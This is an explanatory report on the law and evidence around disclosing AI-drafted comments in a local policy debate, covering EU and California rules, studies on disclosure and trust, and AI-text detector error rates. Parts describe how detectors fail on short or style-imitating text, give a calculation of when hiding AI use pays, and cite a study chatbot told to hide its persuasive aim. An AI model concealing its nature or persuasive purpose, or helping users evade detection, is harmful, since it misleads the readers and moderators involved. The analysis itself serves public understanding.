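Even when the user is a private person, Article 50(2) requires the company that provides the assistant to put a machine-readable mark, usually invisible to people, in AI-generated text. The company must also give people a way to detect the mark. Providers of assistants that were on the market before 2 August had until 2 December 2026 to comply.

Standard editing doesn't require a mark, and the Commission's examples of it include grammar correction, minor stylistic polishing and translation. The Commission also exempts technology that helps people with disabilities communicate, if it only transforms their input and keeps the meaning. An assistant that rewrites a text so that its style, structure and meaning change must mark the result. That includes writing the strongest answer to an opponent for the resident. A reply written from the resident's notes will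 usually need a mark too, but might not if the notes are full and the assistant only tidies them up.

The mark helps the opponent only if they suspect the comment and run it through a detection tool. The Commission encourages platforms to preserve marks, but the AI Act doesn't require this of platforms that only host other people's comments. The mark is supposed to show how the text was produced without identifying the user, so it poses little threat to anonymous posters.

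Article 50(1) matters more for an assistant that answers overnight. It requires providers to design AI systems that interact directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with AI. The Commission counts bots on social networks among these systems. It says that AI agents must disclose that they are artificial and whom they are acting for, and that a system must also disclose its nature when someone asks. An agent that argues with the opponent overnight should therefore tell them it is a program acting for the resident. If the resident reviews each draft and posts it, the opponent is interacting with the resident, so this duty doesn't apply.

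Responsibility is less clear when the resident builds the overnight program from open-source parts. The personal-use exclusion covers only the duties of deployers, so the resident might technically be a provider, with a duty to build in the disclosure. However, the Commission's examples of providers that build systems for their own use are organisations.

### California's bot law

California's 2018 bot law is much narrower than its reputation suggests. Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 17941* prohibits using a bot online to mislead someone in California about its artificial identity, if the purpose is to deceive them about the content in order to sell something or influence a vote in an election. Anyone who clearly discloses the bot does not violate this section.

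This law usually doesn't cover an argument about a bus lane. If the council decides whether to build the lane, the neighbours won't vote on it in an election, and the resident isn't selling them anything. The law might apply if the lane were on the ballot, but someone would still have to prove intent to deceive.

It is also unclear which accounts count as bots. Under Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 17940*, a bot is an automated account whose posts are all, or substantially all, "not the result of a person". ABTL (2019), an association of business trial lawyers, noted that the meaning of these phrases was unsettled, and that a customer-service account that hands over to an employee after a few exchanges might not count as a bot. A resident who types comments by day and lets a program reply at night could make the same argument. Someone who pastes in AI drafts fits the definition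 even less, because a person decides to make each post. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 410* (2025) would have widened the definition to cover the output of generative AI, but in August 2025 a committee held it back.

### False comments to public agencies

The emails against Southern California's gas-heater rules, some of which the named senders disowned, helped prompt a newer law, SB 1159. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 30 September 2026. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 1159* (2026) bans knowingly using AI to falsely represent that a natural person appeared before a government agency, sent it information or otherwise engaged with it. The ban should start in 2027, since most California laws take effect on 1 January of the following year. The section containing the ban includes no penalty.

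*California’s nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026), from the Governor of California, describes the new law as requiring comments at local government meetings to come from real people, not AI bots. A person may still use AI for their own dealings with an agency, as long as the volume and frequency are reasonably consistent with ordinary participation. For example, a resident can have an assistant draft a letter to the council, but if the assistant sends two hundred, the council may be able to treat them as coming from a machine, which doesn't count as a member of the public under these laws.

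Legislators added the permission for AI help in June. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1159* (2026) explained that the bill needed to distinguish fraud from uses such as helping a person with a disability take part. Two civil liberties groups, Oakland Privacy and the First Amendment Coalition, opposed the bill because officials cannot reliably tell which comments come from people. Californians may comment at local meetings under an alias, so checking would require officials to question people who are entitled to withhold their names. The First Amendment Coalition also feared that an agency could declare someone an AI and omit their comment from the record.

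These are serious objections, and the law's remedy doesn't answer them. It lets agencies use detection tools that another California law requires large AI companies to provide. The committee described those tools as covering audio, images and video, so they wouldn't help with an email.

The ban also applies only when AI is used. A campaign that wrote its letters without AI and signed them with residents' names wouldn't break it, though it might break laws on fraud or impersonation. The twelve replies in request 6 would be illegal if the resident sent them to the council as letters from twelve people, but not if the resident posted them on Reddit. It is unsettled whether posting in a thread on the council's own website counts as engaging with an agency.

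The *Comment Integrity and Management Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would place duties on federal agencies, not on commenters. As introduced, it would require agencies to verify as far as possible that a human submitted each comment, and to label mass comments. Agencies could publish one sample letter with the number of similar ones, even if the wording varied. This would partly defeat software that rewords a campaign's letter for each supporter.

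The bill defines a computer-generated comment as one whose substance comes primarily from software. A letter based on the resident's notes probably wouldn't meet that definition, but the assistant's strongest answer would, even if the resident had adopted every word. The platforms' rules mostly don't draw this distinction, and an agency would find it as hard to apply as a platform would. According to LegiScan's *Comment Integrity and Management Act* (2026), a House committee voted 24–19 on 22 July to advance an amended version, but that vote didn't make it law.

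### Undisclosed payment

American law is stricter about hidden payment than about hidden AI, at least in advertising. Under the Federal Trade Commission's Endorsement Guides, anyone who promotes a product must clearly disclose any connection with the seller that readers wouldn't expect and that might affect readers' trust in the endorsement. If the bus company pays the resident to write that its buses are clean and punctual, the resident must disclose the payment, whether or not an AI drafted the comment.

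It is unsettled whether that rule covers a paid comment that says only that the town should have a bus lane. The company may gain passengers from the lane, but the comment is about a public decision, and American courts protect political speech much more strongly than advertising. EU consumer law has a similar limit, since it forbids businesses to pose as consumers only in connection with promoting or selling something. The law would be clearer if the lane were on a California ballot, because the state's election law requires people to disclose in their online posts that a campaign committee has paid them to support or oppose a measure.

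### Anonymous speech and compulsory labels

An American law requiring everyone to label AI-written political comments would face a constitutional objection. In 1988, Margaret McIntyre handed out leaflets she had written against a school tax in Westerville, Ohio. She signed some only as "Concerned Parents and Tax Payers". Ohio fined her $100 because state law required such leaflets to carry the name and address of whoever was responsible.

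In *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995), the Supreme Court struck down an Ohio law against anonymous campaign literature by seven votes to two. The majority held that leaving out one's name is a choice about content like any other, and that the name of a private citizen whom readers don't know adds little to their ability to judge the message. Ohio said the law was meant to prevent fraud, but the state already had laws against false statements in campaigns, and this one also applied to leaflets that were entirely true.

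A compulsory AI label would likewise make people add a statement they would prefer to leave out, even when everything in the comment is true. If a resident uses an assistant because of a disability, the label could reveal something as private as a name. But a label doesn't identify the writer, so it carries much less risk of retaliation, and that risk was one of the Court's reasons for protecting anonymity. Readers may also learn more from knowing that an assistant chose the words than from a stranger's name. Justice Antonin Scalia argued in dissent that anonymity makes wrongdoing easier by removing accountability, and people who want each other's own words in a thread have a similar complaint about undisclosed drafting. *McIntyre* doesn't settle the question of AI labels.

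The Court was more tolerant of requirements to report campaign spending, which it considered less intrusive than making someone sign a personal political leaflet, as Ohio's law did. A law that required the resident to disclose the bus company's payment would therefore be easier to defend than one that required them to disclose their use of the assistant.

### The eight requests under each set of laws

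The table assumes the resident is a private person, the thread is on an ordinary platform, and the council will decide about the lane. Only request 5 involves payment.

| Request | European Union | California and US federal law |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Correct my grammar | No duty for the resident or the provider | No duty |
| 2. Turn my notes into a reply | No duty for the resident; the provider usually has to mark the text | No duty |
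| 3. Write the strongest answer | No duty for the resident; the provider must mark the text | No duty |
| 4. Say I am a nurse | The AI Act requires only the provider's mark | No AI rule applies |
| 5. Leave out the bus company's money | An AI label if the payments are regular and nobody qualified reviews the text; unsettled whether consumer law requires naming the company | Disclosure if the comment promotes the bus service; unsettled if it only supports the lane |
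| 6. Write twelve replies for different accounts | The AI Act requires only the provider's marks | Not covered in the thread; banned under SB 1159 if sent to the council as twelve people's letters |
| 7. Keep answering overnight | The provider must make the program disclose itself and the resident; unsettled if the resident built it | Not covered; the bot law could apply if the lane were on a ballot |
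| 8. Deny that I use AI | Not covered if the resident posts the denial; a program that answers for itself must admit what it is | Not covered |

Many places restrict who may call themselves a nurse, but it is unclear whether a remark in a thread would break such a rule. American courts are reluctant to let governments punish a lie merely because it is false. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down a federal law against falsely claiming to have received military medals. SB 1159 probably wouldn't cover the nurse story even if the resident sent it to the council, because a real person would have submitted the letter and lied only about their job.

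## What disclosure does to readers and to those who disclose

Laws and forum rules that call for AI labels are based on the assumption that readers are better off knowing, but how readers benefit is less obvious. A neighbour who sees "AI-drafted" on a comment about the bus lane might skip it, give its argument less weight, or reply and expect the resident who posted it to answer for it. The experiments suggest that disclosure helps much more with some of these responses than with others.

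### Letting readers choose what to read

A label can help readers choose only if it tells them something they hadn't already guessed, and it often does. Zhu and Molnar (2025), in *Blissful (A)Ignorance*, asked 647 Americans to imagine an email from someone called Alex. The email was a friend's thank-you, a colleague's feedback, or an application to work as a nanny or a data analyst, and ChatGPT had written every version. The researchers told one group that Alex had written every word, a second that Alex had generated the whole message with AI and changed nothing, and a third that it could be either. They told a fourth group nothing about AI. Everyone then rated Alex on ten traits, such as sincerity and diligence.

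People who knew that AI had written Alex's email rated Alex 1.69 standard deviations lower than people who believed Alex had written it, a very large difference. People who were told nothing about AI rated Alex about as highly as those who believed Alex had written the email (the difference was 0.07 standard deviations, which could easily be due to chance). People who knew that either Alex or AI could have written it rated Alex 0.43 standard deviations lower than those who believed Alex had, as if they thought there was a 19.4% chance that AI wrote it. Yet 45.7% of the participants had used AI to write or edit a message to someone in the previous two weeks. After a second experiment, Molnar reported in The Conversation that even frequent AI users assume by default that a person wrote what they are reading.

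People are probably more suspicious of an opponent than of a friend. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025) asked readers of unlabelled policy messages who had written them, and 31% said AI, 39% said a human and the rest were unsure. But the question itself brought AI to mind, and people scrolling through a thread aren't asked it.

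How readers would use this information is less clear. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, asked 1,800 people in the United States and 1,800 in Britain to imagine being contacted by a campaign that disagreed with them on an issue they cared about. People found contact from an AI chatbot less acceptable than contact from a human campaigner, by more than half a point on a seven-point scale, and were more inclined to avoid such campaigns in future. But they were equally willing to take part in the conversation. Real behaviour may differ, since X users replied much less to Grok, which is openly an AI, than to people. Even if most readers would still read a labelled comment, the label lets the others skip it.

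### Correcting for persuasion

An AI label does little to make an argument less persuasive. Gallegos and colleagues had 1,601 Americans read an AI-written message about one of four policies, such as paying college athletes. Some readers were told that "an expert AI model" had written it, some that a human policy expert had, and some saw no label. On average, the messages moved support by 9.74 points out of 100. The AI label changed that by 0.11 points compared with no label, and given the margin of error, it could have removed at most about a fifth of the effect. Of the readers who saw a label, 94.6% believed it. However, the researchers chose policies on which few people had firm views, and the word "expert" may have made the AI label sound like a recommendation. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) found that labels made content seem less accurate but had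 limited wider effects.

Telling people what the AI is trying to do has a larger effect than telling them it is an AI. In July 2026, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr had 1,500 British adults talk to a chatbot that argued for a policy on a campaign's behalf (*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, 2026). It moved their views by 12.6 points without a label and 13.1 points with a prominent AI label. Another group saw the label and the chatbot's instructions, which told it to argue for the policy and hide that it was trying to persuade. Their views moved by 6.3 points. Similarly, in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026), people who had read a warning about a model's political bias rated it as less persuasive.

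In each of Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's groups, at least 98% of people knew they were talking to an AI, so they learned nothing new from the plain label. A label might have more effect in a thread, where people assume a neighbour is typing. But the neighbours in request 5 already know that the resident wants to persuade them, and are unaware only that the bus company is paying. "The bus company pays me" would therefore probably affect them more than "AI-drafted", though perhaps less than the chatbot's instructions affected the study's participants, because an order to hide one's purpose sounds especially bad.

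Making every AI-written argument less persuasive wouldn't be a good result. If the resident's figure for junction capacity is right, neighbours who discount it because of a label end up worse informed. A useful label would make readers more sceptical only of bad arguments.

*Label Over Logic?* (Nahar, Tripto and colleagues, 2026) tested how authorship labels affect readers' judgement of comments under news stories. In January 2026, 505 Americans each rated the logic of 32 comments, half of which contained a fallacy such as a hasty generalisation. Each participant saw the same label on every comment, or no label. Sound comments got similar ratings whatever the label. Fallacious comments scored 2.40 out of 5 with no label and 2.53 when labelled as written by AI, so the AI label didn't make readers more critical. They scored 3.35 when labelled as written by a human and 3.37 when labelled "human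 with AI assistance". A disclosure such as "AI-drafted, my views" may therefore fail to put readers on their guard, since mentioning a human seems to make them less critical. The stories were on fairly neutral subjects, though, and people may read more critically when a comment is about their own street.

### Keeping speakers answerable

A label can help readers judge how much a comment reveals about the person who posted it. In two studies with 399 participants, Khadpe, Wenzel and colleagues presented scenarios in which someone sent a message, for example to thank or apologise. Some messages carried the line "parts of this message were written with the help of AI", and participants treated these as weaker evidence of the sender's moral character (*Explaining the Reputational Risks of AI-Mediated Communication*, 2025). In the bus lane thread, a label might stop neighbours from mistaking the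 resident for a traffic expert after reading one polished paragraph.

Disclosure would also lower trust in a resident who really is an expert. Schilke and Reimann found in *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?* that disclosing AI use makes people seem less committed to their work and less authentic, which lowers trust in them. This would affect careful users as well as careless ones.

It would be better for answerability if the resident said they had checked the comment and would defend it. An opponent can test that promise by asking a question. Readers couldn't question the writer in any of these experiments, so the experiments don't show whether people who disclose give better answers than people who don't.

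### When hiding pays

People who disclose that they used AI usually lose some trust. Schilke and Reimann tested this in 13 experiments with more than 5,000 participants. Ober (2025) reports in *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* that students trusted a professor 16% less when they learned that AI had helped with the grading. Investors trusted firms 18% less if their advertisements disclosed AI use, and clients trusted graphic designers 20% less. According to EGADE's *I Use AI at Work*, trust fell whether disclosure was voluntary or compulsory. The drop was smaller among people who liked technology, but not among frequent AI users.

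Getting caught lowers trust more than disclosing does, so the resident faces a gamble. Suppose that disclosing lowers trust by 10 points on a 100-point scale and that being caught lowers it by 40. If the chance of being caught is *p*, hiding lowers trust by 40*p* points on average. That is less than 10 whenever *p* is below 25%, so on trust alone the resident does better by hiding below that threshold. In general, the threshold is the trust lost by disclosing divided by the trust lost by being caught.

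| Cost of disclosing | Threshold if being caught costs 20 | If it costs 40 | If it costs 80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 25% | 12.5% | 6.25% |
| 10 points | 50% | 25% | 12.5% |
| 20 points | 100% | 50% | 25% |

A 10-point drop in trust is plausible for the kinds of work that Schilke and Reimann studied. If trust starts at 60 out of 100, a fall of 16% to 20% is about 10 to 12 points. The evidence on comments is less consistent. Nahar and colleagues also asked how far people trusted the commenter, and the average was 3.69 out of 5 for "human" and 3.39 for "human with AI assistance", a gap of 7.5 points on a 100-point scale. But commenters with no label averaged only 2.83, so disclosing some AI help raised trust by 14 points compared with saying nothing.

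This doesn't fit with Zhu and Molnar's finding that people treat an unlabelled message as human-written. One possible reason is that Nahar's participants had just spent nearly half an hour looking for fallacies, and had nothing to reassure them about who wrote the comments. They also never saw labelled and unlabelled comments together, as readers of a thread would. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which attributing an Airbnb profile to AI lowered trust only if people believed they were seeing both human and AI profiles. Disclosure in a thread therefore probably lowers trust, but it is uncertain by how much.

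There is much less evidence for the 40 points. Ober reports that trust falls furthest when somebody else exposes the AI use, but gives no figure. *The disclosure dilemma* (Long, 2025) tested public health messages on 1,500 people. Disclosing AI use at the start made the messages less credible, and readers retained 17% less of the information, but the institution kept its credibility. Revealing it afterwards substantially damaged trust in the source. Both results support a number larger than 10, but neither shows that it is as high as 40.

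The chance of being caught depends partly on how well detectors work on short comments. Readers may not catch many people on their own, since Long found that nobody suspected AI in professional-quality messages.

The calculation also leaves out the option of writing the comment by hand. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) asked 802 readers how much of 20p they would entrust to the writer of a political paragraph. Readers who didn't know that AI was involved gave AI-assisted writers 1.56p more than unassisted ones, about 8% of the stake. If that counts as 8 points of trust, posting an AI draft secretly beats writing by hand when the chance of being caught is below 20%. Posting it openly gains 8 points but loses 10, which leaves the writer 2 points worse off than writing by hand, so on these numbers a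 resident who cares only about being trusted would never disclose.

Some people would do better using AI and disclosing it than writing unaided. Readers entrusted 2.49p more, or about 12 points, in the paragraphs where AI had most changed how the writer came across. AI tends to change that impression most for people whose own writing makes a weak one. A resident who writes poor English could therefore use AI, lose 10 points by disclosing it, and still be slightly ahead. This estimate combines numbers from different experiments, so it gives only a rough idea of who gains.

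Hiding AI help is riskier when people deal with each other repeatedly. If each AI-drafted reply has a 3% chance of exposure, independent of the others, the chance of at least one exposure over ten replies is about 26%. With a 40-point loss if exposed, the expected loss from hiding is about 10.5 points, slightly more than the 10 points the resident might lose by disclosing once at the start of the thread. If the resident were caught, neighbours would also doubt their older comments. Someone with an anonymous account can abandon it and start again, which makes the loss from exposure much smaller.

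The result also depends on the resident's conscience. If concealing the AI would bother them as much as losing 10 points of trust, hiding it is never the better choice, even with no chance of being caught. The calculation explains why people are tempted to hide AI use, but it doesn't justify hiding it.

It also leaves out the effect on everyone else. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) classes self-declared AI labels as signals whose reliability depends on social enforcement. Without enforcement, scrupulous people label their comments and lose trust, while people who hide their AI use don't. Those who hide it may even gain trust, because readers find unlabelled items more believable when some others carry a warning. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence* also describes this effect, which persists even when researchers explain the labelling policy. The EA Forum had trouble with careless authors who claimed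 to have edited carefully, which suggests that a reassuring statement attracts people for whom it isn't true.

A forum can encourage disclosure by catching more people who hide AI help or by reducing the trust people lose when they admit it. In *Being honest about using AI at work makes people trust you less* (University of Arizona, 2025), Schilke and Reimann write that the threat of exposure can motivate people to disclose if an organisation enforces the rule strictly, for example with detectors. Strict enforcement also puts people who wrote every word themselves at risk of false accusation. Schilke and Reimann think the loss of trust could be smaller where people treat disclosed AI help as normal.

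### What to say, and where

Softer wording reduces the damage disclosure does to trust and credibility but may not eliminate it. Schilke and Reimann tried saying that AI had only proofread the work, or that a human had reviewed the AI's output, and trust still fell. Florida State University's *New Research on the Effects of AI Disclosure* reports that people found "AI-generated" messages less credible than "AI-assisted" or "AI-influenced" ones. Nahar and colleagues' participants understood "human with AI assistance" as human ideas that AI had polished, and "AI with human assistance" as AI ideas that a human had refined. This is roughly the difference between requests 2 and 3, which most platforms' rules don't distinguish. But the resident chooses the label and can always pick the more flattering one.

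People who disclose AI use in detail may lose more trust than those who disclose it briefly. *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026) compared news articles that had no AI disclosure, a one-line disclosure or a detailed one. Trust fell only with the detailed disclosure, though both kinds led readers to check sources more. About two-thirds of the readers still preferred the detailed version, and most of the others wanted the detail available on demand. In a thread, a user could therefore put a short label on the comment and give a fuller explanation to anyone who asks.

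| Disclosure | Closest test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| "AI-drafted, my views" | "Human with AI assistance" on news comments | Trust of 3.39 out of 5, against 3.69 for "human" and 2.93 for "AI" |
| Degree-of-use label | "AI-generated" against "AI-assisted" | "AI-generated" was less credible |
| One line, with details on request | One-line and detailed notes on news articles | Only the detailed note lowered trust |
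| Profile note | None of these studies | Unknown |
| Answer only when asked | None of these studies | Unknown |
| "The bus company pays me" | A chatbot's purpose and instructions | About half the persuasive effect |

A resident who labels a comment "AI-drafted, my views" discloses that AI chose the words and promises to defend them. If the resident then can't explain the comment, an opponent can fairly say they broke that promise. Trust scores don't capture this advantage, and the exact phrase remains untested.

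A profile note would save the resident from repeating the disclosure in every comment, and would suit someone who always uses AI because of a disability. But few people open a stranger's profile in the middle of an argument. Like Reddit's label for automated accounts, the note would also apply to comments the resident wrote alone.

A user who discloses AI help only when asked loses no trust until somebody asks, and Zhu and Molnar's results suggest that most people won't think to ask. Whoever does ask is probably suspicious already, so even a prompt and honest "yes" may sound like a confession. That answer might reduce trust more than a label at the start would and less than exposure by someone else, but that is a guess.

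## How often AI detectors are wrong about short comments

People who hide AI help in a thread risk getting caught, possibly by a detector. Detectors also flag some comments that people wrote without AI, and how often depends heavily on the tool and the text. In one 2026 test, two commercial detectors flagged none of 495 human-written passages. In another 2026 study, a research tool flagged almost three-quarters of the human comments it checked from one subreddit. Few of the tests used text as short as an ordinary reply.

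### What detectors measure

Some detectors measure how predictable a text is. A language model gives every possible next word a probability, so a detector can use one to find the probability of each word in a comment. The usual measure is perplexity, which is 1 divided by the geometric average of those probabilities. If three words have probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the geometric average is 1/4 and the perplexity is 4, the same as if each word had been one of four equally likely choices. AI text tends to have low perplexity because models mostly choose likely words. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tests AI systems, the commercial detector GPTZero relies on perplexity and on "burstiness", which is how much predictability varies across the text.

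Other detectors, such as Pangram and Originality.ai, are classifiers trained on examples of human and AI writing. Pangram doesn't use perplexity. RAIDAR, a research tool, has a language model rewrite the text and counts the changes, because models tend to alter AI text less than human text.

All these methods work badly on short text. An average over 40 words varies by chance about three and a half times as much as an average over 500, if each word varies independently. A couple of unusual street names can therefore make a short AI reply look human, and a couple of stock phrases can make a short human reply look AI-written. Some replies, such as "Buses already use that road", contain no usable evidence because they would look the same whoever wrote them.

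A detector usually gives each comment a score, and whoever uses it must choose the threshold at which a comment counts as AI-written. In *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, Jabarian and Imas (2025) measured how the threshold affects both kinds of error, using 1,992 human passages and AI versions of each. At a threshold of 0.1, the detector Pangram wrongly flagged 0.1% of the human passages and missed between 0.5% and 1.4% of the AI ones, depending on the model that wrote them. At 0.9, it wrongly flagged none but missed between 1.6% and 3.8%. A forum that worries most about false accusations should therefore set a high threshold and accept missing more AI text.

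The same score can mean different things on different detectors. Jabarian and Imas therefore suggest first choosing the highest tolerable false positive rate, then setting each detector's threshold to stay within it. This works only if a forum measures the rate on the kind of comments its users post.

### Political comments from 2019

Dutta, Jaimini and colleagues (2026), in *A Large Scale Social Web Audit of AI Generated Text Detection Systems*, ran research detectors on political comments posted on Reddit and under YouTube news videos. They treated every comment from 2019 as human-written. GPT-2, an early language model, came out that year but is very unlikely to have written more than a handful of the comments, so almost every flag on a 2019 comment was a mistake.

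The researchers trained RAIDAR and Ghostbuster (which uses word probabilities from several weaker language models) on the datasets from their original papers. They tuned both to a false positive rate of 1% on test data from the same datasets. They used Binoculars (another perplexity-based detector) and RADAR (a trained classifier) as released. The table shows the share of 2019 comments that each detector flagged.

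| Source of comments | RAIDAR | Ghostbuster | Binoculars | RADAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats subreddit | 17.9% | 13.3% | 15.2% | 62.5% |
| Republicans subreddit | 11.2% | 18.1% | 14.6% | 40.0% |
| BlackPeopleTwitter subreddit | 8.7% | 12.5% | 21.4% | 72.9% |
| CNN videos | 13.9% | 17.3% | No figure | 66.0% |
| MSNBC videos | 16.9% | 21.4% | No figure | 69.2% |
| Fox News videos | 14.8% | 18.6% | No figure | 65.6% |

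The two detectors with a 1% target flagged about 9% to 21% of these comments. RADAR was so inaccurate that its flags were almost meaningless.

The same detectors flagged only slightly more comments from 2024 in most of these places, even though chatbots were common by then. Ghostbuster, for example, flagged 17.3% of the CNN comments from 2019 and 17.6% of those from 2024. Nearly all the 2024 flags could therefore be false alarms, though someone who saw only that year's figure might conclude that AI wrote about a sixth of the comments.

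Dutta and colleagues also conclude that detectors are slightly more likely to flag liberal comments than conservative ones, but the evidence is mixed. RAIDAR and RADAR flagged more comments from the Democrats subreddit than from the Republicans one, Ghostbuster did the reverse, and Binoculars showed almost no difference. On YouTube, all three detectors with results flagged more comments under MSNBC videos than under Fox News ones, but RAIDAR and Ghostbuster flagged fewer under CNN videos than under Fox News ones. Many of these gaps are smaller than the margins of error. A forum can't assume that a detector will be politically neutral, or predict from this study which side it will flag more often.

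These tools would probably do worse on real threads. The researchers left out comments of 50 tokens or fewer (roughly 40 words) because the detectors were even less reliable on them in early trials.

### Commercial detectors on reviews, blogs and books

Jabarian and Imas tested three commercial detectors and found far lower error rates. Their human-written texts all date from before 2020. The table shows how often each detector wrongly flagged these texts as AI-written, from longest to shortest.

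| Human text | Average length | Pangram | GPTZero | Originality.ai |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novel excerpts | 967 words | 0% | 0.5% | 0.3% |
| News articles | 460 words | 0.1% | 1.0% | 0.3% |
| Blog posts | 199 words | 0% | 0.5% | 0% |
| Restaurant reviews | 133 words | 0.8% | 1.0% | 2.2% |
| Amazon reviews | 80 words | 0.5% | 2.4% | 1.7% |
| Amazon reviews under 50 words | Not given | 1.9% | 3.0% | Not tested |
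| Restaurant reviews under 50 words | Not given | 2.5% | 3.3% | Not tested |

The last two rows are the closest to a reply in a thread. They come from only 160 human-written passages under 50 words, so one misjudged review can move a rate by more than a percentage point. Jabarian and Imas left Originality.ai out of this part because it returned no score for some of the passages. GPTZero also missed more AI text at this length. It missed 12% of the short Amazon reviews that Claude Opus 4 wrote, while Pangram missed 1.5%.

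These figures make the detectors look somewhat more accurate than they are. For the table, Jabarian and Imas chose the best threshold for each detector and genre using the same texts on which they measured its errors. Pangram's best threshold was 0.002 for restaurant reviews and 1 for novels, and a moderator who pastes in a comment wouldn't know which to use. But Pangram also did well with an ordinary threshold of 0.5 for all texts, wrongly flagging none of the full set of human passages and missing at most 2.7% of the AI ones.

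Epoch AI tested newer versions of the three detectors, available in June 2026, at their default settings. The human-written texts were 495 passages of about 500 words by 99 well-known bloggers, fiction writers and scientists. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of them. Originality.ai flagged 19, including 16 passages of fiction. Zero flags in this test don't prove that a detector never flags human writing, since a detector with a true false positive rate of 0.5% would still flag none of 495 independent passages about one time in 12.

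The detectors also caught nearly all the text that models wrote from a basic prompt. They did worse when a model imitated a particular author's style. Pangram missed 10% of those passages, GPTZero 11% and Originality.ai 18%. For science writing, every detector missed about a quarter or more. People can have innocent reasons for imitating a style. Neel Nanda, for example, has Gemini match his own. The lack of a flag is therefore weak evidence that a comment's author wrote it unaided.

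### Why the results differ so much

The audit and the commercial tests used different tools. Jabarian and Imas also tested an older open-source detector based on the RoBERTa model, which wrongly flagged between 31% and 78% of the human passages, depending on the genre. So their texts weren't easy for every detector to classify.

Accuracy also depends on the kind of text. RAIDAR and Ghostbuster met their 1% target on the datasets their developers had used, but missed it badly on political comments. Those comments are informal, full of slang and references to earlier remarks, and often angry. A detector that has seen few comments like these can easily misclassify them. When Dutta and colleagues retrained RAIDAR on human comments it had wrongly flagged, its false positive rate fell from 14.8% to 9.3% on the Fox News comments and from 16.9% to 15.3% on the MSNBC ones. Pangram's makers say they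 also repeatedly retrain their detector on difficult human examples, which may partly explain why it does better. The human-written passages Epoch AI used, by contrast, were mostly by professionals and ran to 500 words, which should make them among the easiest human texts to classify.

None of these studies ran Pangram or GPTZero on the 2019 comments, which would be the most useful comparison for a public argument. Pangram's browser data does give a rough upper limit on its false positive rate. Even if people wrote all of the 1.9% of Reddit replies that Pangram didn't class as human-written, the rate would be about 2%. That is far below the rates in the audit, but the true rate could still be far above the one in 10,000 that Pangram claims. The data left out replies under 50 words, so the limit doesn't apply to them.

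A reasonable guess is that the best commercial detector wrongly flags between almost none and 2% of human comments of 50 to 100 words. A free tool of unknown origin could be wrong ten times as often or more. An opponent who posts a screenshot showing "98% AI" usually hasn't said how often the tool is wrong, and that score isn't necessarily the probability that AI wrote the comment.

### Second-language writers and other groups

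In 2023, Liang and colleagues ran seven detectors on 91 human-written essays for the TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers. On average, the detectors flagged 61% of the essays as AI-written, but they made few mistakes on essays by American eighth-graders. This is probably because people writing in a second language tend to use common words and simple constructions, which give a text low perplexity. OpenAI withdrew its own text classifier the same year, according to Information Age's *Anthropic's Claude to watermark AI-generated text*.

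Those detectors are long out of date, so 61% is no guide to current error rates, but later work suggests that the problem hasn't disappeared. Pratama's *The accuracy-bias trade-offs in AI text detection tools* (2025) tested GPTZero and two other freely available tools on the abstracts of 72 journal articles, half of them by authors at institutions in English-speaking countries. It reports a trade-off between accuracy and bias that disadvantaged non-native authors and some disciplines. With 36 abstracts in each half, one mistake changes a group's error rate by almost three percentage points, and an author's workplace only roughly indicates their first language. Abstracts are also much more formal than comments.

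Pratama's test also included abstracts that a person wrote and a chatbot then made more readable. The correct label for such a text is unclear. Jabarian and Imas note that detectors can't yet show at what stage someone used AI.

The 2019 audit found higher error rates for some other groups. Ghostbuster flagged 27% to 30% of the YouTube comments about LGBTQ+ people, compared with 17% to 21% of the general comments on the same channels. RAIDAR also flagged a higher share of the comments about LGBTQ+ people. In the BlackPeopleTwitter subreddit, RADAR and Binoculars flagged more comments than in the two party subreddits, while RAIDAR and Ghostbuster flagged fewer. A detector with a low average error rate can still have a high error rate for people who write in a particular way or about a particular subject.

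### How many flags are mistakes

The share of a detector's flags that are mistakes depends on the base rate, which is the proportion of comments in the venue that AI wrote, as well as on the false positive rate. Suppose AI wrote 500 (5%) of a forum's 10,000 comments, and a detector catches 450 (90%) of those. With a false positive rate of 1%, it also flags 95 of the 9,500 human comments, so 95 of its 545 flags, or 17%, are mistakes. With a rate of 15%, which is typical of the audit, it flags 1,425 human comments, and 76% of its flags are mistakes.

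In general, the share of flags that are mistakes is *f*(1 − *b*) ÷ [*f*(1 − *b*) + *cb*], where *b* is the base rate, *c* is the share of AI comments the detector catches and *f* is the false positive rate. When AI comments are rarer, a larger share of flags are mistakes, because there are fewer AI comments to catch and slightly more human comments to flag wrongly. The table repeats the calculation with a base rate of 2%, which is closer to Pangram's figure for Reddit replies.

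| False positive rate | People wrongly flagged if AI wrote 5% | Share of flags that are mistakes | People wrongly flagged if AI wrote 2% | Share of flags that are mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 1 | 0.2% | 1 | 0.5% |
| 1% | 95 | 17% | 98 | 35% |
| 15% | 1,425 | 76% | 1,470 | 89% |

The table counts each comment as coming from a different person. Brookings' *Detecting AI fingerprints* says even a 1% rate is unlikely to be good enough for many practical uses, such as spam detection and education. The same is true of a busy forum that punishes people automatically. False accusations would be rare if Pangram's claim of one in 10,000 held for short comments, but nobody outside the company has established that it does.

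If a moderator checks only suspicious comments, a larger share of them will be AI-written. If AI wrote half of them, a detector with a 1% false positive rate would make about one mistake for every 90 correct flags. Even with a 15% false positive rate, only about 14% of its flags would be wrong. But this assumes that the moderator and the detector make unrelated mistakes. If both tend to flag polished phrasing, the moderator will check the human comments that the detector most often mistakes for AI.

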